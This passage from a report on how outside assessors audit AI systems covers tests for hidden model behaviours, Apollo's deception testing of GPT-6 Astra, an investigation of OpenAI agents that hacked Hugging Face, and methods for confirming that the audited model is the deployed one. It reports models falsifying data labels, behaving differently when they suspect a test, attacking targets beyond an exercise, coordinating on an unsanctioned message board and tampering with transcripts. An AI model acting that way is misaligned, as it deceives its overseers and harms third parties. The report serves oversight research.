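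There were exceptions. In one version of a model biased against particular laws on AI, ordinary chat found the bias in one run out of 16, and a tool that splits activations into interpretable features found it in eight. Black-box methods with a helper found it in 15. None of the white-box tools helped with another behaviour, praising researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. User sampling exposed it, because the users the model invented kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

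Ordinary chat failed in almost two thirds of runs, so these results don't show that a public chat window is good enough for an assessor. The three best tools count as black-box, but they need many queries and control over the exact text that reaches the model, which an operator may not allow. An access agreement that just says "black-box" could therefore mean a success rate of either 35% or 58% in this experiment.

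The ranking of the tools may also change. The main results come from a single base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and its flaws came from narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops gradually. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents might close some of the gap. The success rates are probably higher than those of an assessor who has to commit to one conclusion, because neither making ten guesses nor accusing a model carried a penalty.

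### Three days with Astra

Assessors of a real model can't check their findings against a known answer. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Apollo Research used six artificial environments to test a near-final version for strategic deception and sabotage. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo had three days, and on two of them it had fast access to a version that showed its reasoning text.

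In one of these, Astra worked on a simulated research project about the welfare of AI models and falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100 runs. Astra falsified nothing in a further 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare.

The 95% confidence interval for Astra's rate runs from about 0.1% to 0.3%, so the samples were large enough to show that it falsified labels much less often than Sol did in this test. Yet Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that Astra was either aligned or misaligned.

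One reason was *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Astra's reasoning text included statements that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest setting for reasoning effort, and in 50.6% at the highest. For the older GPT-5.5, the share was 27.7% at the second-highest setting. Apollo could not compare Astra with Sol in this way because it had no access to Sol's reasoning text. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use, and another 10,000 runs in the same environment would only measure its test behaviour more precisely.

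Apollo could not solve this by discarding the runs in which Astra mentioned a test, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic found when it examined the internals of Mythos 5. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's reasoning text also contained less incriminating information about its behaviour than Sol's did.

A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make bad results harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which it seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. But Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only targets it correctly believed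 were fake, the results would be much weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the results.

Apollo's other reason was the short testing period. Three days is near the short end of the range Charnock and colleagues found in their survey. Extra weeks would have let Apollo try to find out what made its environments look artificial and build better ones.

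OpenAI could run a more realistic test because it had records of real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and Sol each continue them from the same point, with simulated tool responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks. This figure is not strictly comparable with Apollo's 41.1%, since the tasks and settings differed, but it suggests that tests built from real work are more convincing. They are still not fully convincing, since the rate in the original records was only 0.76%. An outside assessor would need access to internal records to build such a test.

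A summary in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that evaluation awareness is a reason to give external evaluators deeper access, including white-box access. Such access could help assessors see when a model represents its situation as a test, and so which good results to discount. But the probes in the sandbagging game reacted to double negatives, so assessors would first have to show that a probe for test awareness does not have similar problems.

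Apollo Research's verdict on Astra resembles a financial auditor's disclaimer of opinion. In February 2026, Apollo had declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the list of evaluations in its *A Science of Scheming*. An overseer who saw only the 0.17% figure would probably have been reassured.

### Whether black-box access is enough

The view that outsiders need to look inside a model is older than the problem of evaluation awareness. In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit. Public external audits of the leading models had by then relied on little more than queries. They compared auditing a model this way to judging software without reading or changing its source code.

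A large model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so what black-box assessors find depends on their guesses about which ones matter. They tend to miss failures that only unusual inputs set off, such as backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it normally refuses). Queries can also lead them to the wrong conclusion. For example, a system might pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased.

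In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways than source code access to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

Cen and Alur argue that assessors need at least black-box access, mainly because its results can clearly be attributed to the system. If a recruitment tool rejects a candidate, that rejection is the tool's own output, whereas a pattern in its weights or training data may or may not affect its decisions. Black-box tests also do not require developers to reveal trade secrets, and they are relatively cheap to repeat. The same test works on different systems and still works after a developer changes the training method. Assessors can also run it before release, on cases that have not happened yet.

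Cen and Alur would supplement black-box access with word probabilities or other information where the claim being assessed requires it. They doubt that assessors often need access to the whole training process, because an audit that many companies have to undergo cannot be designed around the details of each system. Casper and colleagues want the depth of access to increase with the scrutiny the situation demands. So the two papers mainly disagree about where to start and how much to trust evidence from inside the model.

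The experiments give each side some support. In the sandbagging game, black-box methods missed Cedar and training access caught it, as Casper and colleagues would expect. The searchers' trouble with their probes and the performance of the white-box tools in AuditBench both fit Cen and Alur's worry about evidence that nobody can confidently interpret. But both experiments used models that might hide something, whereas Cen and Alur's argument is strongest for claims about measurable results, where the assessor knows what to count. One such claim is that a recruitment tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

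Their point about attribution also needs qualifying, because an answer that clearly comes from the product may not come from the model under test, as the testers of Fable 5 discovered.

Access of any kind only gives assessors the opportunity to collect evidence. They still need the right hypothesis, enough time to test it and an estimate of how often their method is wrong. White-box access still matters, because the searchers could not have trained Cedar without permission, however skilled they were. But an overseer should also ask what the assessors did with their access, because an operator could open its model's weights to a team with three days and no reliable tools, and receive very little scrutiny.

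### The Hugging Face investigation

The best public record of how findings change as access grows comes from an investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents were working on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the exercises were scored. They coordinated the attack on a message board they had set up without permission.

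Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they could find out from inside OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the exercises contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The investigators did not look at OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's plans to prevent another one. They also did not study how the behaviour had developed in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

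OpenAI also set the period in scope, 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded two developments that OpenAI reported: agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

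| Visit | What the investigators had | What they could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries; later about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million entries | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same data, answers about how OpenAI had put it together, and more computing capacity | A better account of the agents' reasoning, but probably with important events missing |
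| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts from a simple search, some of which they already had | A nearly complete record of the activity on the main message board, and the order of events |

At the first visit, the investigators did not know how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts or what share of the activity they contained. They wrote in their first draft that this kept them from drawing confident conclusions. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a list of broader data that would give them more assurance, but offered to continue with what they had if the report stated the limits clearly. OpenAI chose to continue, saying that collecting all the data would take much longer.

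They made the second visit partly to ask about the data. OpenAI explained that it had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This is a sensible way to investigate a break-in quickly, but it favours the parts of the attack the company already knows about.

The investigators then estimated how much was missing by using the message board, which included posts from agents whose transcripts OpenAI had not handed over. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one in the transcripts they had. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and they could trace only three of those. A sample of 15 is tiny, but OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30%. OpenAI then collected a fuller set and invited the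 investigators back.

This time OpenAI selected transcripts with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board during the incident. The investigators repeated their check with a new sample of 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and identified the likely author of six more, leaving one unexplained. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the data contained only a bit over 90% of it because many transcripts were missing short stretches. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from about 86% to 97%.

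Access to nearly all the transcripts changed the investigators' account of what had happened, as well as their confidence in it. After the second visit, they still could not tell how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. With the fuller transcripts, they could see who had written and read each message, and reconstruct projects that involved dozens or hundreds of agents. They counted about 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 took part in the attack. They also learned that a word they had taken for the name of a phase in a large project was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to the others.

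The check could reveal missing activity only if it had left a message on the board, and the agents had also communicated elsewhere, though probably much less. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that passed through the same internal software, but the investigators did not examine that estimate carefully. Some records were also unreliable because agents had tampered with parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though as far as the investigators could tell, they did so only in small and obvious tests.

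Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI to have AI agents do most of the analysis. Those agents produced more than a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Although they had access to more than 90% of the relevant activity, they had to trust a model supplied by the operator to interpret much of it.

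OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

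A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected that it was not independent in any sense, since OpenAI had so much editorial control and could refuse to invite the investigators again. The point about future invitations resembles the one Gyges made about Anthropic, and the investigators' own admission supports it. But "in any sense" goes too far, because the investigators chose their own analyses, showed that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts had missed most of the activity, and published conclusions embarrassing to the company.

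Some limits on the investigators' access remained to the end. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. They also could not query that model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so that its own researchers could not use it either.

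That is a reasonable precaution with a model that has just taken part in an attack, but it ruled out experiments. The transcripts show that many agents had impossible exercises and looked for ways to cheat. To find out whether the model would have joined the attack anyway, someone would have to run it again under different conditions.

About 5% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the others ran on a model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype the company never intended to release. Apollo had assessed Sol, and dates that assessment to 9 July, two days before hundreds of agents were breaking into Hugging Face. It found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming in Sol than in the models Apollo used for comparison.

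## Checking that the system shown is the system in use

Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, so its results apply to the released model only if OpenAI changed nothing important before release. Most AI assessments depend on a similar assumption. Software reviewers have tried for much longer to replace that assumption with evidence, and one of their best-documented attempts involved British telephone networks.

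### Huawei's source code in Britain

Few AI assessors have had anything comparable to the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which the Chinese company Huawei opened in Oxfordshire in November 2010. Huawei set it up under an agreement with the British government, which wanted to manage the risks of relying on the company's equipment for phone and broadband networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the reviewers needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited their independence every year. From 2014, a board chaired by a senior British cybersecurity official reported on their work. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), the centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019 and completed 42 product evaluations that year.

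The reviewers read *source code*, the text that programmers write. Network equipment runs a *binary*, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from the source. The reviewers' findings apply to the equipment only if that source produced that binary. They can check by building the binary themselves and comparing it with the one in the network. HCSEC called a match *binary equivalence* and tolerated differences that somebody could explain.

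HCSEC first tried this in 2011 and failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only the source code for features that British telecoms companies had bought. There may have been an innocent commercial reason for that selection, but nobody could rebuild the product from it. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017, three months ahead of the deadline. All the new packages contained more code than the old ones.

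Reviewers with the full source code also could not confirm that it matched the software in use. In its 2018 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board described a build process that was not repeatable, so the same source did not reliably produce the same binary. Engineers from both sides worked on four products and got one of them to build repeatably. Until reviewers could confirm the match, the Board could offer only "limited assurance".

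A year later, no British network had been able to install even that one version, because it depended on versions of other software that the networks did not have. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2019 that Huawei's build computers contained leftovers from earlier builds and unrelated source code. Some build tools were out of support, and some produced different results from one run to the next. The Board concluded that nobody could be confident that the code HCSEC examined was the code used to build the software in British networks. It was also hard to know whether a flaw that Huawei had fixed in one build was fixed in another.

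By the 2020 report, HCSEC had verified equivalence for eight builds. The Board doubted this would last, because Huawei had achieved it through a special project for Britain rather than through its normal build process. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) found that Huawei had provided another year's matching builds, eight in all, as expected. Huawei had also promised equivalence for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. But the reviewers found no overall improvement in the quality of the software.

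The earlier reviews were still useful despite the missing link. HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British telecoms companies in 2018 alone, and a flaw in the code it read probably existed in the networks too, since most of the code would have been the same. The missing link mainly weakened findings of no flaw, which could not safely be extended to a binary that might have come from different code. AI assessors face the same asymmetry. An overseer who sees a test copy of a model deceive its user has reason to worry about the live product, but has much less reason to relax if the copy behaves well.

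The Board noted in 2019 that a proven link in itself gave no assurance about the equipment's quality or security. In the year HCSEC verified its first eight builds, it also found critical flaws in broadband equipment. Huawei's fix included a new command that switched off some of the product's protective checks.

Without reproducible binaries, an overseer has equally weak evidence that the code it reviewed is running in the network, whoever the supplier is. A message on a cryptography mailing list, *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, argued that it was unfair to demand reproducible binaries only from Huawei, because real operating systems and firmware seldom had them. This is a fair complaint about how Britain treated one supplier, but it does not help the overseer check which code is running.

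### Reproducible builds and Thompson's compiler

Reproducible builds, the remedy that HCSEC wanted, have since become much more common in free software. A build is *reproducible* if anybody can repeat it with the same source, tools and instructions and get a bit-for-bit identical file. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, reports on progress in Debian, a free operating system made up of tens of thousands of software packages. The obstacles are usually mundane details, as many programs include the time of the build or the name of the folder where it took place, so two builds differ even when nobody has tampered with them.

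Debian records the environment of each official build in a file. Independent machines use it to recreate the environment, rebuild the package and compare the result with the one Debian distributes. About 97% of packages for ordinary PC processors in Debian's next release passed this check. This year Debian began generally blocking new packages that fail the check, and older ones that used to pass but now fail, from entering the release. Only about 83% of security updates to the current release passed. That figure covers fewer than a hundred packages, but it matters because users tend to install urgent patches quickly.

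Anyone can run such a rebuilding service, and Levsen wants more people to do so, since a single service would only move users' trust from Debian to him. If several unconnected parties get the same file, an attacker would have to compromise all of them or something they all use.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an attack of the second kind in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). The attack targets the compiler and works in three steps.

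1. Change the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords, it adds a secret master password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source would notice this.
2. Add a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it inserts both changes.
3. Compile this source once, install the resulting binary as the official compiler, and delete both changes from the source.

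From then on, a reviewer could read every line of both programs' source code and find nothing wrong, yet the compiler would still add the master password every time. Reproducible builds would not help either, because everyone who used that compiler would get the same compromised binary and be reassured that their copies matched. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not entirely create yourself, and he pointed out that the same trick could be hidden at an even lower level, in a processor's microcode.

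*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) offers a good partial answer that uses a second, unrelated compiler. The reviewer compiles the suspect compiler's source with the unrelated one, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler's binary has not been tampered with, this second result should match it exactly. The unrelated compiler does not have to be perfect, but it must not contain the same trick. Reviewers still have to trust that compiler, but they can choose which one to use, and an attacker has to corrupt two independent compilers instead of one.

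Model weights resemble a compiled binary, since training turns data and code into numbers that nobody can easily read. But an assessor can't rebuild a large model to see whether the numbers match. Repeating the training would be very expensive, and the new weights would probably differ anyway, because chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Most checks on AI systems therefore compare the model shown with the model in use, without verifying that either came from the stated data and code.

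### Comparing the answers of two interfaces

The simplest comparison needs only black-box access. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether two sets of answers to the same prompts could come from the same probability distribution. One set comes from a reference, such as published weights that the assessor runs on its own computers, and the other comes from the service under test.

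Models usually answer at random to some degree, so the assessor can't just look for identical answers. Gao and colleagues instead count how many positions in two answers contain the same token. Call this count *k*, after suitable scaling. If *P* is the reference distribution and *Q* that of the service, the distance between them is

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

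where *x* and *x*′ are answers from the reference, *y* and *y*′ are answers from the service, and all of them respond to the same prompt. The first two terms measure how much answers from one source resemble each other, and the last measures how much answers from different sources do. If the sources are the same, the terms cancel. To see whether a measured distance is too large to be chance, the assessor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate it. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled sets give a distance that large, the test reports a difference.

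In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected typical alterations with a median probability of 77.4%. The alterations included hidden watermarks and *quantization*, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save money. The test also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the model was fine-tuned on code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It almost always detected when one model had replaced another, except within the Llama family, where it detected some swaps only about 75% of the time. It was weak at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which probably matters little to most overseers.

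Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that did not fit the published weights at either of two accepted precisions. Some deviated as much as if they had used a completely different model, although the test can't show why. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this, and its code and data are public, so others can repeat the work.

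An assessor can use the same method when the weights are secret, taking the copy that the operator provided for the audit as the reference and comparing its answers with those from an ordinary customer account. The operator should not be able to tell that the account is the assessor's, or it could send the assessor's queries to the audited model and everyone else's to another one.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because two different distributions can have a distance of zero under this measure and the test covers only the prompts the assessor chose. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. On mathematics and science questions, the test distinguished the answers one service sold as GPT-5's from those of the official model. The paper warns that passing the test does not certify that a service is faithful.

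Partial substitution is harder to detect. Suppose a service sends a random share *q* of requests to another model, *R*, and answers the rest with the advertised model, *P*. Its distribution is then (1 − *q*)*P* + *qR*, and its distance from *P* is *q*² times the distance between *P* and *R*. If *q* is 5%, that distance is 400 times smaller than under full substitution, so the assessor needs roughly 400 times as many answers to detect it, or about 100,000 instead of 250. This is still affordable at the prices Gao and colleagues paid, but an operator might notice so many queries. Substitution that depends on the subject, as with Fable 5's filters, is much easier to detect if the assessor asks about that subject.

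### Hashes fixed before the audit

Assessors who receive files can make a stricter comparison. A *cryptographic hash* is a short code, typically 64 characters long, calculated from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same code. An operator can publish the hash of its weights without revealing anything useful about them. If it later gives an assessor a file with the same hash, both sides know that the file has not changed since the hash was published. Calculating the hash takes minutes even for very large models.

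Above all, the operator should publish the hashes before it knows what the assessor will examine, so that it cannot prepare a cleaner version of the chosen item. For logs, the operator can hash each entry, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash is left. That final hash commits the operator to the whole collection. To prove later that an entry was in a collection of a million, it needs to supply only about 20 other hashes. Levsen hopes to use public logs in a similar way, so that people who rebuild Debian packages can compare their results.

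Such a commitment might have helped at HCSEC. If Huawei had published a hash of each product's complete source in 2010, the reviewers would have seen at once that the partial copy did not match.

But a hash only shows that a file hasn't changed since the commitment. If an agent had already tampered with a log, as some did before the Hugging Face investigation, the hash matches the tampered version. It also doesn't show which file the servers have loaded. An operator could commit to one set of weights, give the assessor that set and run another. A hash can also raise false alarms, since a copy with rounded weights gets a different hash even if it behaves almost identically.

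### Attestation by secure hardware

An assessor can use a server's processor to check what the server has loaded. Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a *secure enclave*, which the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) includes enclaves among the safeguards for outside tests of AI models, mainly because they could protect secrets during remote work. The feature that helps an assessor check that the system shown is the one in use is *remote attestation*, which usually works as follows.

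1. The assessor sends the server a fresh random number.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the program in the enclave, along with the settings and weights if the designers included them.
3. The chip signs this hash and the random number with a secret key that its manufacturer installed.
4. The assessor checks the signature with the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the hash with that of the audited files.

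The random number stops the operator from replaying an old reply. Because the model runs on the chip more or less normally, attestation slows it down far less than a mathematical proof of each step would. Attestation can also be repeated for every session, so both customers and assessors could check it.

The attestation result depends on the manufacturer, its secret keys and the chip's design. Researchers have extracted secrets from several generations of enclaves, and physical access to the machine makes some of these attacks easier. AI operators often have physical control of their own servers, which is a problem if the operator is the party under suspicion. Thompson's remark about microcode also applies here, because attestation makes the overseer rely on the part of the computer where Thompson thought a trick would be hardest to detect.

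A matching hash is also of little use unless someone knows what the attested program does. The assessor must either read its source code and rebuild it, which requires a reproducible build, or trust the operator's description. An operator with the problem HCSEC had in 2019 could attest that a certain binary was running but be unable to show which source code it came from.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

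Cryptography can remove the need to trust the chip. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing why. The operator first commits to its weights, for example with a hash. For each answer, it then proves that these weights produce this output from the given input. Anyone can verify the proof without learning the weights. The same technique could prove that the committed model reached a certain score on a published test.

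If the mathematics is sound, a false proof has practically no chance of passing. This is much stronger than a statistical test, but it needs the operator's cooperation and a lot of computation. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image classifier with 68 million parameters, and in 2024 they judged such methods too slow for large language models. A language model makes one prediction for every token, so at 41 minutes each, proofs for 250 answers of 50 tokens would take almost a year. Cryptographers have since built much faster systems, including some for language models, but producing the proof still takes far more computation than producing the answer.

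Spot checks would reduce the number of proofs needed. The operator could commit to all its answers, and the assessor would then choose a few at random for proof. If another model had produced 5% of the answers, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The operator could not produce a valid proof for that answer. This works only if the operator has to commit before it knows which answers will be checked.

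In principle, an operator could also prove that it trained a model with a particular program on particular data. The proof would have to cover the whole training run, which involves far more computation than a single answer. It would also have to cover how the trainer generated the random numbers, or the trainer could still insert the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described. Even a complete proof would not show that the declared data was suitable or honestly labelled.

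### What a verified match leaves open

Each of these methods verifies a particular item, but the behaviour an overseer cares about usually depends on several. The table shows which changes to the invented coding agent each method would detect. It assumes that the hash covers only the weights and that attestation also covers the program that runs them.

| Change | Equality test from a customer account | Hash of the weights | Attestation | Proof for each answer |
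|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model answers all customers | Very likely to detect it | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
| A filter sends one subject to another model | Detects it if the prompts cover that subject | Misses it | Detects it if customers check every session | Detects it |
| The operator changes the system prompt | Detects it if the test answers change noticeably | Misses it | Misses it unless the hash includes the prompt | Detects it only if the proof reveals or fixes the prompt |
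| The agent gets wider permissions inside the company | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Equality testing, the cheapest method, does surprisingly well because it examines what customers actually receive, after prompts, filters and routing have had their effect. The cryptographic methods give much firmer answers but cover less of the system. An assessor could sensibly combine them, using hashes to check that the audited files match the attested ones and equality tests to look for effects from anything the hashes leave out. The operator could also put the system prompts, filter settings and permissions into the same committed package as the weights. Any change would then alter the hash, even if it made no difference to behaviour, so somebody would have to decide which changes require a new test.

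None of this covers the last row of the table. Tlaie and Farrell stress that a general-purpose model's behaviour can vary a lot with its setting. They argue that looking inside the model helps, because an evaluator may find harmful abilities that exist in every setting. That seems right for abilities, but whether the agent would use them, and whether anybody would stop it, depends more on the setting.

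Assessors often work in a copy of the operator's environment, which may be cleaner than the original. The Board overseeing HCSEC raised a similar concern in 2019. Huawei tested some software in the exact configuration that a telecoms company planned to use, and the Board warned that this could hide serious faults that would appear once the configuration changed. HCSEC therefore examined whole network deployments as well as single products, though it completed only four deployment studies in 2019.

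Assessors can instead test the live system. Charnock and colleagues report that in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. A copy of the system might have had some of the same vulnerabilities, but probably not any that came from how staff had set up the real one. However, testing a live system can disrupt it and exposes the assessor to more confidential information.

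A match between the system shown and the system in use also lasts only until one of them changes. In 2019, British telecoms companies used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station across four networks. Huawei described them as one product line, but its patches were so large that HCSEC had to analyse different code for each company. In another case, a company installed a text-messaging system despite the problems HCSEC had reported, intending to upgrade to a version that HCSEC could evaluate. It had not done so by the 2018 report. AI operators can change a model or prompt in an afternoon. Gao and colleagues suggest using a service's own earlier answers as the reference, so an assessor could save a set of answers on the day of the audit and repeat the comparison every week for a few dollars. If the answers differed, the overseer would know to stop relying on the old report, though not what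 had changed.

Someone also has to choose which items to verify. Eight matching builds gave no information about Huawei's other products, just as a proof about one model gives none about a model the operator never declared. The Board wanted the British government's cybersecurity centre to be free to pick any product for review. In 2020, a contractual matter limited that freedom in practice, and the Board objected that no contract or negotiation should unduly constrain it.

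## Checking that no layer has been left out

A reviewer who is free to pick any product can pick only from the products they know about. Assessors of AI systems usually learn what exists from the operator's own lists of models, deployments and logs. They can check that each listed item is genuine, but to find items the operator left off, they need information from outside the list.

### What a random sample can find

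Suppose an operator uses its models in 1,000 internal deployments, and ten of these have a serious fault. An assessor gets the complete list, picks 259 deployments at random and examines them without error. Each faulty deployment has a 74.1% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that the sample misses all ten is roughly 0.741¹⁰, or 5%, so the assessor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

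Now suppose the operator leaves some of the faulty deployments off the list, and the assessor draws 259 from the rest.

| Faulty deployments off the list | Chance that the sample includes at least one fault | Faults that even a check of the whole list would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0 |
| 5 | 78% | 5 |
| 9 | 26% | 9 |
| 10 | 0% | 10 |

A larger sample does not solve this identifiability problem. If all ten faulty deployments are missing from the list, the assessor could examine every listed deployment and truthfully report no faults. The report would look the same if the operator had no faulty deployments.

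*AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, requires financial auditors looking for omitted items to sample from a source that would include them. To find unrecorded sales, for example, an auditor can pick shipping documents and look for each shipment in the sales records. To find unrecorded debts, the auditor can look at payments made after the end of the year, since a company that pays in January for goods it received in December already owed the money at year-end.

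An AI assessor could pick jobs at random from the records of the software that assigns jobs to chips, then look for each one in the operator's list of training runs. For deployments, the assessor could start from the login credentials the operator has issued to AI agents. The operator controls these sources too, but different staff usually keep them for different purposes, so anyone hiding a deployment would have to alter two sets of records consistently. The check fails if one person can alter both, or if the activity left no trace in either.

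Auditors also test how a company produced the list. They may watch an employee run the database query, read its filter settings and compare the row count with the original system's. Wijk and colleagues made a similar check in the Hugging Face investigation. The software store the agents had used as a message board held about 20 million entries, but the investigators' copy contained only the 1.2 million whose names began with "zz", the agents' usual way of starting a message. With help from an OpenAI researcher, the investigators examined the other 18.8 million and concluded that they did not look like deliberate communication, although the vast majority seemed related to cheating on hacking tasks.

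Sometimes the operator cannot produce an item the assessor has picked. The PCAOB standard tells auditors to consider whether their conclusion would still hold if the missing item were wrong. If it would not, they should look for other evidence and consider what the gap implies about the managers' honesty. Suppose an assessor asks for 259 session logs, gets 256 and finds no deception in them. If the three missing sessions were all deceptive, 1.2% of the sample would be deceptive. That might be acceptable if the limit were 5%, but not if it were 0.1%.

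### Adding up the computing time

An assessor who knows the total amount of something can check whether the listed items add up to it. For AI, the obvious total is computing power, because every training run and every answer takes time on a chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could use this to prove that it had not trained a model above a certain size. The developer would provide verified records of all the work in its data centres and show that none of it contributed to such a model and that the work added up to the data centres' total capacity.

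*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that the operator needs to show only that too little unverified chip time remains for a violation, so the verified share does not have to reach 100%. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the assessor can verify 6.9 million of them, the remaining 300,000 are not enough for a secret training run that needs two million.

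But those 300,000 chip-hours equal more than 400 chips running all month, which could be plenty to serve an undeclared model to the company's own engineers. This approach, called *compute accounting*, is therefore much better at detecting a large hidden training run than a small hidden deployment. Deception by a coding agent takes hardly any extra computing time, so the method can't reveal it directly.

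The assessor also has to judge how much chip time the declared work needed. An operator could claim that a job took 1,000 chips for a week when 700 would have been enough, and use the other 300 for something else. One option in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is to assume that the operator ran its declared work efficiently, so the assessor would credit the job with only 700 chips. This prevents the trick, but an honest operator with inefficient software would be left with a lot of unexplained capacity.

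Limits on the connections between chips avoid this difficulty. If a group of chips can exchange data only slowly with the rest, it cannot work as part of a larger training run of the usual kind, whatever it is computing. The assessor can therefore rule that out without a complete account of what the group is doing.

Operators that rent their chips receive invoices from a cloud provider, which has a financial interest in billing for everything they use. An operator with its own data centres would supply both sides of the comparison, unless the assessor counts the chips or gets sales figures from the manufacturer. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should have access to information on how a company allocates its computing power. However, Charnock and colleagues cite a METR finding that AI developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal use, so some may not have a reliable total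 to share.

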